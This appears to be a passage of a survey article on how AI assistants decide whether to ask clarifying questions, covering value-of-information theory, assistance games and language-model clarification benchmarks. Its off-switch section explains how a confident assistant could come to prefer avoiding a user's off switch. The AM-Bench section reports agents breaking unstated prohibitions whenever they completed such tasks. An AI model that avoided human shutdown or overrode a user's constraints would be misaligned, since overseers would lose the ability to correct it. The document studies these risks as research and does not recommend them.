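The seat question has no value because the answer wouldn't change any booking, so asking it is a mistake if it takes the user any time or effort at all. On an airline that took seat requests, the same question with the same information gain could be well worth asking.

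However, two questions can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the assistant can ask about the fare twice, in different words, and each answer is independently right 60% of the time. One answer alone is worth nothing, so an assistant that considers one question at a time would never ask. But with probability 0.28 both answers are "cheapest", which makes the cheap flight worth 7.71 instead of 7, so the pair is worth 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.2. The best plan is to ask once and to ask again only if the first answer is "cheapest", which happens 52% of the time. This plan is better than not asking if the burden of each question is less than about 0.13.

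A complete solution of the POMDP handles such cases. If W(b) is the value of a belief when the assistant may ask as often as it likes before acting, then

$$W(b) = \max\Big\{V(b),\; \max_q \Big[-c(q) + \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,W(b'_a)\Big]\Big\}$$

where c(q) is the cost of a question. The first term is the value of acting now. The second is the value of the best question, counting all the questions that might follow it. Computing W exactly is rarely possible, because each answer leads to a new belief with its own tree of questions. In their game played in ordinary language, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one step ahead for this reason.

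### Why a free answer can't hurt on average

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit the concept of value of information to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). A classical result is that this value is never negative, meaning that a Bayesian who gets an answer for free can expect to do at least as well as without it.

The proof compares an assistant that uses the answer with one that ignores it. Let x* be the best action under the current belief b. After any answer a, the assistant can still choose x*, so the best action under the new belief is at least as good:

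$$V(b'_a) \ge \sum_\theta b'_a(\theta)\,U(x^*, \theta)$$

Averaging both sides over the possible answers and rearranging the sum on the right gives

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\,V(b'_a) \;\ge\; \sum_\theta \Big[\sum_a P(a \mid q)\,b'_a(\theta)\Big] U(x^*, \theta)$$

The bracket contains the average posterior probability of θ, which must equal the prior for this step to hold. By Bayes' rule, P(a | q) b′ₐ(θ) equals P(a | q, θ) b(θ). The probabilities of all answers add up to 1 for each θ, so the bracket equals b(θ). The right-hand side is then the expected reward of x* under b, which is V(b), and the proof is complete.

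In the flight example with 80% reliable answers, the probability of "cheapest" moves to 0.857 or to 0.273. The average is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, the probability the assistant started with, which confirms the step. A learner can expect to become more certain about the objective, but it can't expect its probability for any particular objective to rise, because then it should have raised that probability already.

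An assistant that violates this condition can do worse by asking than by not asking. Suppose it concludes from any reply that the user wants the cheapest flight. It then books the cheap flight every time and earns 6 on average, one less than if it had not asked. Whether language models update this way is an empirical question.

The proof assumes that the assistant finds the best action under each new belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues can't search all possible responses, so they have a language model propose several and take the best. They show that asking is never worse than acting at once if the assistant considers enough candidates. The proof also concerns only the average outcome. When answers are right 80% of the time, one user in five ends up with a flight worth 0, although the compromise would have been worth 7 to each of them.

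### Questions in the middle of the work

The flight example has two phases, first questions and then a single action. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that such games are equivalent to active reward learning. The equivalence also requires the game to be *communicative*, which means that the user's actions don't affect how the world changes, as restated in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022).

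The equivalence holds because the assistant gets no new information in the second phase. Its belief stays fixed, so the best it can do is maximise expected reward under that belief, which is what a reward learner does once it has passed on its distribution over reward functions. Only the problems are equivalent, though. An active reward learning algorithm that picks questions by information gain would still ask about the seat.

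On TalkRL, Shah described several advantages of dropping the two phases. The best known is that the assistant can make plans that depend on a later answer, as with Alice's pie. Another is that it can leave a question until it matters. Shah imagined a new household robot that first has to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks when the owner likes to have dinner, then what colour the owner would paint the house, then where the owner would hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to θ, and a module that only learns rewards cannot determine which of them will come up.

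The timing of a question can determine whether it is worth asking. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner will ever repaint the house, that knowing the colour would then add 3 to the payoff, and that asking reduces the payoff by 0.5. Asking today changes the payoff by 0.05 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.35 on average. Waiting, and asking only if the house needs paint, changes it by 0.05 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.125 on average. The robot that waits still gets the information if it is needed, but usually doesn't have to ask.

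The assistant can also learn without asking, by watching what the user does while they both work. In Shah's example, a robot starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, because that is obviously helpful. When it notices its owner collecting ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch someone bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't learn and help while the same pie was being made.

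A better prior over the user's preferences makes many questions unnecessary, and an assistant may have evidence for one even before the user does anything. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a newly arrived robot can infer some of their preferences from what it finds. The method works especially well for things the robot should leave alone, which people tend to forget to mention. But a robot that relied on this evidence alone would favour the status quo and rarely change anything, so Shah treats it as a prior for the robot to update as it interacts with people.

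Sometimes the assistant can neither ask nor observe. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a game in which the assistant learns nothing about the reward function until a certain time, when it learns all of it. When no rewards are at stake before then, the best policy is to reach a state from which the assistant can do well on average across the possible reward functions. In the kitchen, that means making a crust that suits all three pies and not using up the cherries.

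Shah told TalkRL that the whole paper assumes assistants that solve the mathematical problem optimally. He also distinguished how a system behaves from how people train it. Training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like either a reward learner or an assistant, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether the system will ask at the right moment.

### Waiting for approval

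An assistant can also learn about θ by announcing an action and giving the user a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) analyses this case. A robot is considering an action worth u to the user, but it is unsure of u. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

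A user who knows u and decides rationally will allow the action only if u is positive, so waiting yields the larger of u and 0. The robot should therefore prefer to wait, since

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0)$$

This is an instance of the theorem about free answers, where the human's decision about the switch is the answer. The two sides are equal if the robot is sure of u's sign. If it thinks u could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

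Suppose the assistant is about to buy a non-refundable ticket that is worth 10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Buying it yields 2 on average and doing nothing yields 0. Proposing it first, by asking "Shall I buy this one?", yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the user will turn down a bad ticket. That is 4 more than buying without asking, and the user can answer the question without describing any preferences.

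If users make mistakes, a proposal differs from an ordinary question. Let b be the probability that the ticket is good and p the probability that the user decides correctly. Proposing yields 10 × (b + p − 1) on average, and buying at once yields 10 × (2b − 1). When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, an assistant that leans towards buying does better by proposing only if p is greater than b. For example, an assistant that is 95% sure a ticket is good and thinks users decide correctly 90% of the time expects 9 from buying and 8.5 from proposing.

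The theorem doesn't protect against this loss because its proof assumes the assistant can still choose x* after hearing the answer. With an off switch, the user's decision is final. This makes the switch useful for safety, but it can also give a confident assistant with a low opinion of its user's judgement a reason to avoid it. Keeping the assistant uncertain removes that reason only if the uncertainty is real and the assistant has a reasonably accurate estimate of how often its user errs.

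### Solving a game with 10^400 goals

An assistance game with two objectives and three flights can be solved with a calculator. Laidlaw and colleagues built their Minecraft game with the hidden house plan to find out whether anyone could solve one of realistic size. Each block adds 1 to the reward if it brings the building closer to the plan and subtracts 1 if it takes it further away, so an assistant that considers only the next block should place it if it is more than 50% sure that the block fits the plan.

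This rule caused the first method they tried to fail. That method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong. The reward also depended on the other player, whom the assistant couldn't control, so the benefit of a rare good block was hard to detect. The clearest pattern in the data was that building lost points, so the assistant learned to build little or nothing. PPO did well when it knew the house's plan, so the difficulty came from the hidden goal.

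AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. AlphaZero can work out what each move leads to because it knows the rules of the game. In the house-building game, the rewards and the other player's moves depend on the plan, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network to predict both from what has happened so far. The search uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

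They tested the assistants in 1,000 games on houses that had not appeared in training, with a simulated player that imitated human builders.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of past steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
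| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The player finished more of the house with about a fifth less work. Turning off the search after training didn't change these results, so the network had learned to act well without it. Real players took significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant and much more helpful than one trained mainly by imitation.

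The theory predicts some of the assistant's behaviour. It digs the foundation after watching the player mark the outline, which, like making the pie crust, requires little knowledge of the plan. When it built the walls of one house too high and the player broke a single block, it inferred the correct height from that one correction and removed the rest of the excess.

But this assistant can't ask a question. Its more than 20,000 possible actions are all moving, placing a block, breaking one or doing nothing. The experiment shows that an assistance game with an enormous hypothesis space can be solved well enough to help real people, which many had doubted. It doesn't test whether the same training would produce good questions. Asking might rarely be worthwhile in this game, since the assistant can learn by watching the player and a wrong block is easy to fix.

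AssistanceZero is also a best response to one model of the player, so its usefulness depends on that model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several player models and got the best assistants from one that combines imitation of human players with tree search.

### Learning each other's signals

There is no theorem on how close AssistanceZero comes to the optimum. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides such guarantees for a simpler game, in which neither side starts with a model of the other. In each of the game's T rounds, the user sees the current objective θ and acts, the assistant sees only this action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The objective can change from round to round.

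The user and the assistant have to develop a shared code, in which each of the user's actions earns reward and also gives the assistant information about the objective. Even a small game with 10 objectives and five actions on each side has about 30 billion possible codes, because there are 5^10 ways for the user to assign actions to objectives and 5^5 ways for the assistant to respond to those actions.

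The measure of success is *assistance regret*, which compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same objectives:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The factor α is the fraction of the best pair's reward used as the target. The paper gives efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players begin with a shared table that translates sequences of user actions into assistant policies, regret grows only as √T, and halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors.

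The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve vanishing regret per round against a target higher than 63% unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The same number appears in the volume removal result because both results rest on submodularity, or diminishing returns. Here the returns diminish as the players add entries to their code.

In these algorithms, the user works out a good pair of policies from all the objectives so far and changes policy rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly whenever the user does change. The assistant can use any method that tracks a changing target at the best possible rate. The user's part is much more demanding, and real people don't recompute a joint policy from a record of everything they have wanted. The guarantee also requires the sequence of objectives to be fixed before the game starts, and the paper proves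 fundamental limits on learning when later objectives can depend on earlier play. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who asks for a cheap flight and then needs a hotel near the airport because of the flight the assistant picked.

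## How are language models trained to ask, and do they ask when it pays?

Unlike the house-building assistant, a language model can ask any question it can put into words, but ordinary training gives it little reason to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the cause is how developers collect human feedback. Raters usually rank several possible next replies in a conversation without seeing what each would lead to. A complete answer that guesses what the user meant then looks better to them than a question, even if the guess is wrong for many users.

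An optimal assistant decides whether to ask by weighing its uncertainty about the objective, the downside of asking, and how much the answer would improve its final action. Most methods for training language models to ask leave out at least one of these.

### Imitating people who ask

In *Assistance with large language models*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) made the first explicit attempt to train a language model to behave like the assistant in an assistance game. They started from AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs each vague search query with several clear questions it could mean. For each of 611 vague queries, human labellers wrote a clarifying question and one reply per meaning, which produced 1,771 dialogues. The researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce these dialogues and direct answers to 12,311 clear questions. The model itself had to determine whether to begin with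 an answer or a question.

In the tests, another copy of GPT-3 played the user. On vague questions, 16.1% of the model's final answers exactly matched a correct one, compared with 14.0% for a version that couldn't ask. On clear questions the two versions scored about the same, 24.2% and 24.4%. The model failed to ask about 44.6% of the vague questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which clear questions far outnumbered vague ones. When they trained another model on 611 vague and 611 clear questions, it failed to ask about only 7.1% of the vague questions, but its accuracy fell to 13.1% on vague questions and 16.7% on clear ones.

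The researchers could also force the model to ask or to answer by supplying the first words of its reply, which makes it possible to calculate how asking affected accuracy. Asking raised accuracy from 13.4% to 16.6% on vague questions but lowered it from 24.4% to 20.5% on clear ones. Asking without a penalty can't hurt an optimal assistant on average. This model probably did worse on clear questions because it had never seen a clear question being clarified in training and because the simulated user gave poor replies.

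Imitation rewards the model only for writing what the labellers wrote. The labellers' sense of what is vague affects the data, but the training doesn't account for the burden a question puts on the user or whether it led to a better answer. How often the model asks therefore depends on the mix of training examples, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that developers wouldn't necessarily know the best mix in real applications.

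### Rewarding a question for the answer it leads to

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, judged questions by their results. One model asks the questions, and a second plays a user with a written persona that the first can't see. GPT-4 does see the persona and writes an ideal reply to the user's request, which might be for a pasta recipe. For each pair of request and persona, the researchers generated ten conversations of up to three questions and kept the best one:

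$$s^* = \arg\max_s \log p_0(g \mid t, s)$$

From ten candidate conversations about a request t, the researchers selected the conversation s with the highest p₀(g | t, s), the probability that the original model assigned to the ideal reply g. Without any conversation, that probability is p₀(g | t), which is the same for all ten candidates. The selected conversation is therefore also the one that raised the probability the most, so the method selects for information about the ideal reply. The researchers then trained the model on the selected conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, the trained model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

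This method doesn't penalize questions, and Andukuri and colleagues set the length of each conversation at random, so the model never has to decide whether another question is worthwhile. Training the model on questions alone made it worse at answering and risked teaching it only to ask. The researchers prevented this by ending each training conversation with a reply from the previous version of the model. When they used GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model began to make things up, probably because those replies contained details about the user that the conversation had never revealed.

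Zhang, Knox and Choi's method compares asking with answering. The AmbigQA dataset lists the answers that people expect to the same query, and the researchers simulate one user for each. A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected it, and a clarifying question's score is the share who get the answer they expected after replying to it. Suppose five users send the same query about football, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. The best direct answer scores 0.6, while a clarifying question that separates the two groups can score 1. If all five mean soccer, both options score 1, and the method chooses the direct answer.

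In this example, the value of information is the difference between 1 and 0.6, with the proportions of simulated users as the prior. The burden of asking counts only in the rule for ties, so a question that helps one user in a hundred is preferred even though it delays the other 99. In tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, this training improved the match between the systems' answers and the expected ones by 4 to 5% over standard feedback. It also made a model 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask.

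### A stated price for each question

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* adds a price. Its reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the final answer})$$

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes the values of α and β. If α is 2, a question is worth asking when it raises expected accuracy by more than 2 points. The model can also use extra words to answer several interpretations at once, which resembles booking the compromise flight.

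Because a single conversation can earn a high reward through a lucky guess, the method averages the reward of each course of action, such as asking first and then giving one answer, over all the listed interpretations of a query. It then trains the model on the best conversations that follow the course with the highest average. This training signal includes all three considerations, although the method represents uncertainty as a list of interpretations that it treats as equally likely.

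The table shows how often three Google models asked clarifying questions about queries from AmbigQA. Gemma 2 9B, the smallest, received this training. The two larger models were only told about the penalty for asking in their prompt.

| Model | Questions free | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |

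The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, but it lost reward by listing several answers too often.

### Rewarding information gain

Two methods from 2026 reward the information in the user's reply. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a shop's order system. After each tool call, the small model can put a question to the user or stay silent. Its reward for a question q with reply a is

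$$r = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log p(g \mid x, q, a) - \log p(g \mid x)\Big]$$

where g is a description of the user's true goal, L is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and x is everything that has happened so far. The difference in brackets has the same form as the logarithm of b′ₐ(θ)/b(θ) in the formula for expected information gain. Each training conversation thus supplies one sample of the quantity that Bıyık and colleagues' robot calculates before it asks.

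The model gets a reward of zero if it asks nothing, and there is no penalty for asking. A Bayesian assistant never expects to lose information by asking a question, so this reward would never give it a reason to stop. Yet the trained model asked only 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. Deng and colleagues explain that needless questions add distracting text, which lowers the probability the model assigns to the true goal and makes the reward negative. If so, the model learned to ask fewer questions because it handles irrelevant text poorly, and a model that ignored such text would not have this reason to ask less.

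Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to about 27%. The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain amounts to a few tasks per agent. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user reveal details only in response to specific questions, because with a more forthcoming user the model could have earned its reward by asking something generic.

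Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combine information gain with two other rewards in a method called CIGAsk. One scores the final answer by how many words it shares with the correct answer. The other uses labels that mark which queries are ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for answering one directly or asking about a clear query. The researchers switched these rewards on and off for a seven-billion-parameter model that answered questions about tables in financial reports.

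| Rewards in use | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | Answer score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

If asking carries no penalty, a reward for the final answer is in principle enough to teach optimal asking. In practice, the model hardly learned to ask from this reward. It never asked before this training, so there were probably too few good questions to reinforce. Similarly, when Laidlaw and colleagues trained their first house builder, it placed good blocks too rarely to learn from them.

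When the model asks depends mostly on the labels, which mark whether a query is ambiguous but not whether a question is worth the user's time. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, roughly three in five of the model's questions would go to users whose query was already clear.

| Training method | Uncertainty about the objective | Cost of asking | Effect on the final answer |
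|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Krasheninnikov and colleagues) | Only in the labellers' choice of what to ask about | None | None |
| STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues) | A hidden persona | None | Probability of an ideal reply |
| Simulated next turns (Zhang and colleagues) | Spread of the answers users expect | Breaks ties | Share of users who get their answer |
| Self-play with prices | A list of interpretations | A price per question | Accuracy |
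| Information gain (Deng and colleagues) | Change in the probability of the true goal | None | None directly |
| CIGAsk (Li, Wu and Meng) | Ambiguity labels and the change in the probability of the right answer | A fixed penalty on clear queries | Overlap with the right answer |

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Most models in use haven't had this specialised training. They may ask few questions because they fail to recognise that a query is ambiguous, or because they recognise it and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested recognising ambiguity and asking for clarification separately, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When ten models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most of them identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification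 most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. Many models also judged clear questions to be ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was a general tendency to see it. The second test also included an instruction to answer the question, which discourages asking. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the newest models it tested were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

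Changing the prompt can close some of the gap. When an agent reports a single confidence score, a low score can mean that the task is hard or that the request is unclear. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two kinds of uncertainty separately and ask the user whenever their uncertainty about the request passed a threshold. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked necessary information, this improved the agents' choice of when to ask by an average of 73% over a single score, across five models including GPT-5.1, on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, so the rule accounts for uncertainty but not for the value of information.

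Ali, Sieker and colleagues (January 2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, checked whether models ask when they are likely to be wrong. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, and has to pick the right grid or ask if it is uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of cases, ranging from 6% when the grids looked very different to 17% when they were more alike. It tended to ask when it was more likely to be wrong. In an earlier round without the option to ask, it had correctly answered 71% of the cases it later asked about, compared with 91% of all cases.

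The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked a question in 24% of cases, but not more often in the harder ones, and only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. A person replied to all 116 questions, rewording the description if the question was irrelevant. The model's accuracy on these cases then fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of only four cases, although the replies should have raised it.

### Asking in the middle of a task

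An agent on a long task must also decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for contacting the user. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude.

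To measure how much a late answer helps, the researchers disabled the tool and supplied the missing information at fixed points. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded for a different set of shorter tasks. A missing goal leaves it unclear what the agent should produce, and a missing input leaves it unclear which data to use.

| When the agent gets the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
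|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of work that depends on the missing information. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on it, an answer at time t is worth at most (1 − C(t)) times its value at the start, because the agent can't undo those actions. Alice's robot can make the crust before it asks, but an agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has no similar work it can do first. By this measure, GPT-5.2 and Claude ask about goals far too late, though each curve is based on at most 28 combinations of task and model.

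*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3. Each model worked on 48 tasks in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with context and run its tools. The task instructions were either complete or had one of six kinds of gap, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in one harness, NullClaw, but in only 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Ask rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a single ask rate for GPT-5.6 would be misleading.

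The agents in AM-Bench received no replies to their questions. Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when a constraint was missing, such as a ban on reading certain files. Agents with full instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time, so the 3.2% figure implies that agents asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with a missing constraint, if the tasks they asked about were typical.

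The agent finished the task in 77.5% of those runs, and each time it finished, it broke the unstated rule. Nothing prompts the agent to ask about a missing prohibition, because the omission doesn't stop the work as a missing goal tends to. An optimal assistant would need a prior that users may care about things they haven't mentioned, like the one Shah proposed for household robots.

### Compared with people and with the optimal policy

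People ask selectively too. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a customer who asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only the kind of drink this customer probably wants, or ask which kind they want. Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind, and δ the loss from listing everything, on a scale where a useless answer is a loss of 1. The short list then has an expected loss of ε, and the full list has a loss of δ. If the bartender doesn't ask, the smallest expected loss, compared with knowing what the customer wants, is the smaller of ε and δ. This is the *expected regret*, and it equals the value of a question that would remove all uncertainty. A question therefore has much value only if the bartender is unsure and the full list is long.

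The choices of 125 participants fitted this pattern. When the menu had four drinks of each kind, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When it had only two of each kind, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything but not more likely to ask.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction, such as fetching a pot from a cupboard. Two possible cupboards instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points. A third cupboard made no difference, although it raises the chance of a wrong guess from a half to two thirds. More serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating by about 4.5 points. So, at least when they imagine the situation, people respond to both uncertainty and stakes, but not in proportion to them.

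*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people in actual conversations rarely asked directly about ambiguous references and instead acted on an assumption, whereas language models sometimes asked. Acting first can be optimal if mistakes are easy to fix, so people aren't necessarily wrong to ask less often than models.

The self-play experiment gives the most direct comparison between a trained model and an optimal policy. The optimal policy was chosen in hindsight, by finding the course of action with the highest expected reward for each query and each penalty for asking. On AmbigQA, this policy asked about 36% of ambiguous queries and 20% of clear ones, and the trained model asked about 40% and 26%. On ambiguous queries, however, the model earned an average reward of 6.6, compared with 15.8 for the optimal policy. No real assistant could match a policy chosen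 in hindsight, but the model also often asked about the wrong queries. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, the model made the right change in only 45% of the cases where it should have started or stopped asking. In the tests on financial tables, it made the right change in 62% of such cases.

The games in which models are trained to ask are also simple. Zhang and colleagues' method and the self-play method allow at most one question, which must come before the answer, so the model can't learn to do the safe part of a job first and ask later. Deng and colleagues' model can ask between tool calls, but its reward doesn't account for the work wasted by asking late.

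None of these training methods varies the penalty for a mistake according to its consequences. The self-play reward varies the penalty for asking a question, but it deducts the same number of points for a wrong answer whatever the user would have done with it. A model can learn from this to ask less when the penalty for asking is high, but it gets no practice in asking more when a mistake would have serious consequences, for example before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

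## Do free-form questions beat classical queries, and does information gain improve them?

A language model can write questions without special training, including questions about things nobody listed in advance. Classical preference queries are limited to what was listed, but they come with a rule for choosing the most informative query. Since 2023, researchers have compared the two approaches and tried to combine them, usually by having a language model write the questions and using a formula to choose among them.

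### Open questions, labels and written instructions

Li and colleagues' article-recommendation experiment with GPT-4 was part of a larger comparison with 388 participants. In two other tasks, GPT-4 predicted when a participant would consider it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings the participant would accept as email addresses. Each participant used one method for five minutes and then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the transcript. The score measured how much the probability GPT-4 gave to the correct answers rose over the five minutes, so methods that improved the predictions early scored higher.

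Li and colleagues call their approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). It uses open questions, yes-or-no questions and invented cases. Other participants wrote their own instructions instead. For news articles, the researchers also tested *pool-based active learning*, in which a program picks existing items for a person to label. Their program sorted the articles into 15 clusters and asked about one article from each cluster in turn.

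In the article task, GATE did significantly better than pool-based active learning, especially with open questions. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions in all three tasks, though not significantly in the loaf-of-bread task. In the email address task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written instructions than with no information. That may be chance, but some participants also described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

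Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. They also overestimated how much their instructions covered. For the articles, they rated the coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward.

Each combination of task and method had only 19 to 31 participants, and the active learning program selected articles for variety instead of information gain. The selection method probably mattered little, since results with simulated users were similar when the program picked articles at random or by the model's uncertainty. But GPT-4 also interpreted the labels, whereas classical methods use a Bayesian model for this. The experiment therefore shows only that open questions beat labels when a language model interprets both.

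### What an open answer can contain

Suppose a reader has one favourite among ten equally likely topics and always chooses it when it is offered. A query that compares two topics includes the favourite 20% of the time, and otherwise the reader picks at random. The assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, but on average 0.8 bits of that comes from the random picks, so the query yields 0.2 bits of information about the favourite. A yes-or-no question that divides the topics into two groups of five yields 1 bit. "What is your favourite topic?" yields log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

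An open answer can also go beyond the ten topics. When GPT-4 asked about online communities, one participant said they used Reddit to fine-tune what they saw and disliked feeds that were too generic. A choice between an article on science and one on politics could not reveal this. Another participant, asked about stealing bread from a large corporation, approved of doing it to feed a family but not to get back at the company. This answer gives a reason, as answers to Basu and colleagues' feature queries do, but the participant didn't have to pick it from a list.

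Participants could answer freely in every version of GATE, even when the question called for a yes or no. When asked whether email addresses should allow subdomains and special characters, one participant allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. The yes-or-no questions could therefore yield more than one bit of information, which may help explain why they did so well.

### Pairwise queries put into words

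*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compares open-ended questions with OPEN, a fuller version of the classical method. In OPEN, GPT-4 first names ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The user's objective is represented as a vector of weights on these features. OPEN represents its belief about the objective as a sample of these vectors, whose weights initially vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.

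Each option in a query has two of the ten features, which makes 45 possible options and 990 pairs. OPEN chooses the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with two sample articles. After each answer, OPEN reweights its sample with the same logistic formula Sadigh and colleagues used for driving, fits a bell curve to the result and draws a new sample from that curve. To predict a preference between two real articles, GPT-4 scores their features and OPEN applies the weights.

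Each group of about 40 people used a different combination of question and prediction method. The test was to predict which article they chose in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*.

GPT-4 was worse than OPEN both at choosing comparisons and at learning from them. OPEN predicted better from pairs it had selected than from pairs GPT-4 had made up, and it also predicted better than GPT-4 when both used the same questions and answers. The wording mattered too, since participants who had to interpret the lists of features themselves specified their preferences much less accurately.

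When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than pairwise queries, whichever system had chosen the pairs. But the fully classical method, in which OPEN both chose the pairs and made the predictions, did better still. So the advantage of open questions in GATE depended partly on a language model interpreting the answers. The comparison lacks the most interesting combination, open questions with Bayesian predictions, because OPEN has no formula for the probability of a free-form answer.

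Some participants also found GPT-4's open questions repetitive, and one complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". GPT-4 had been prompted to cover many topics, but it had no record of what was still uncertain.

### Looking for an even split

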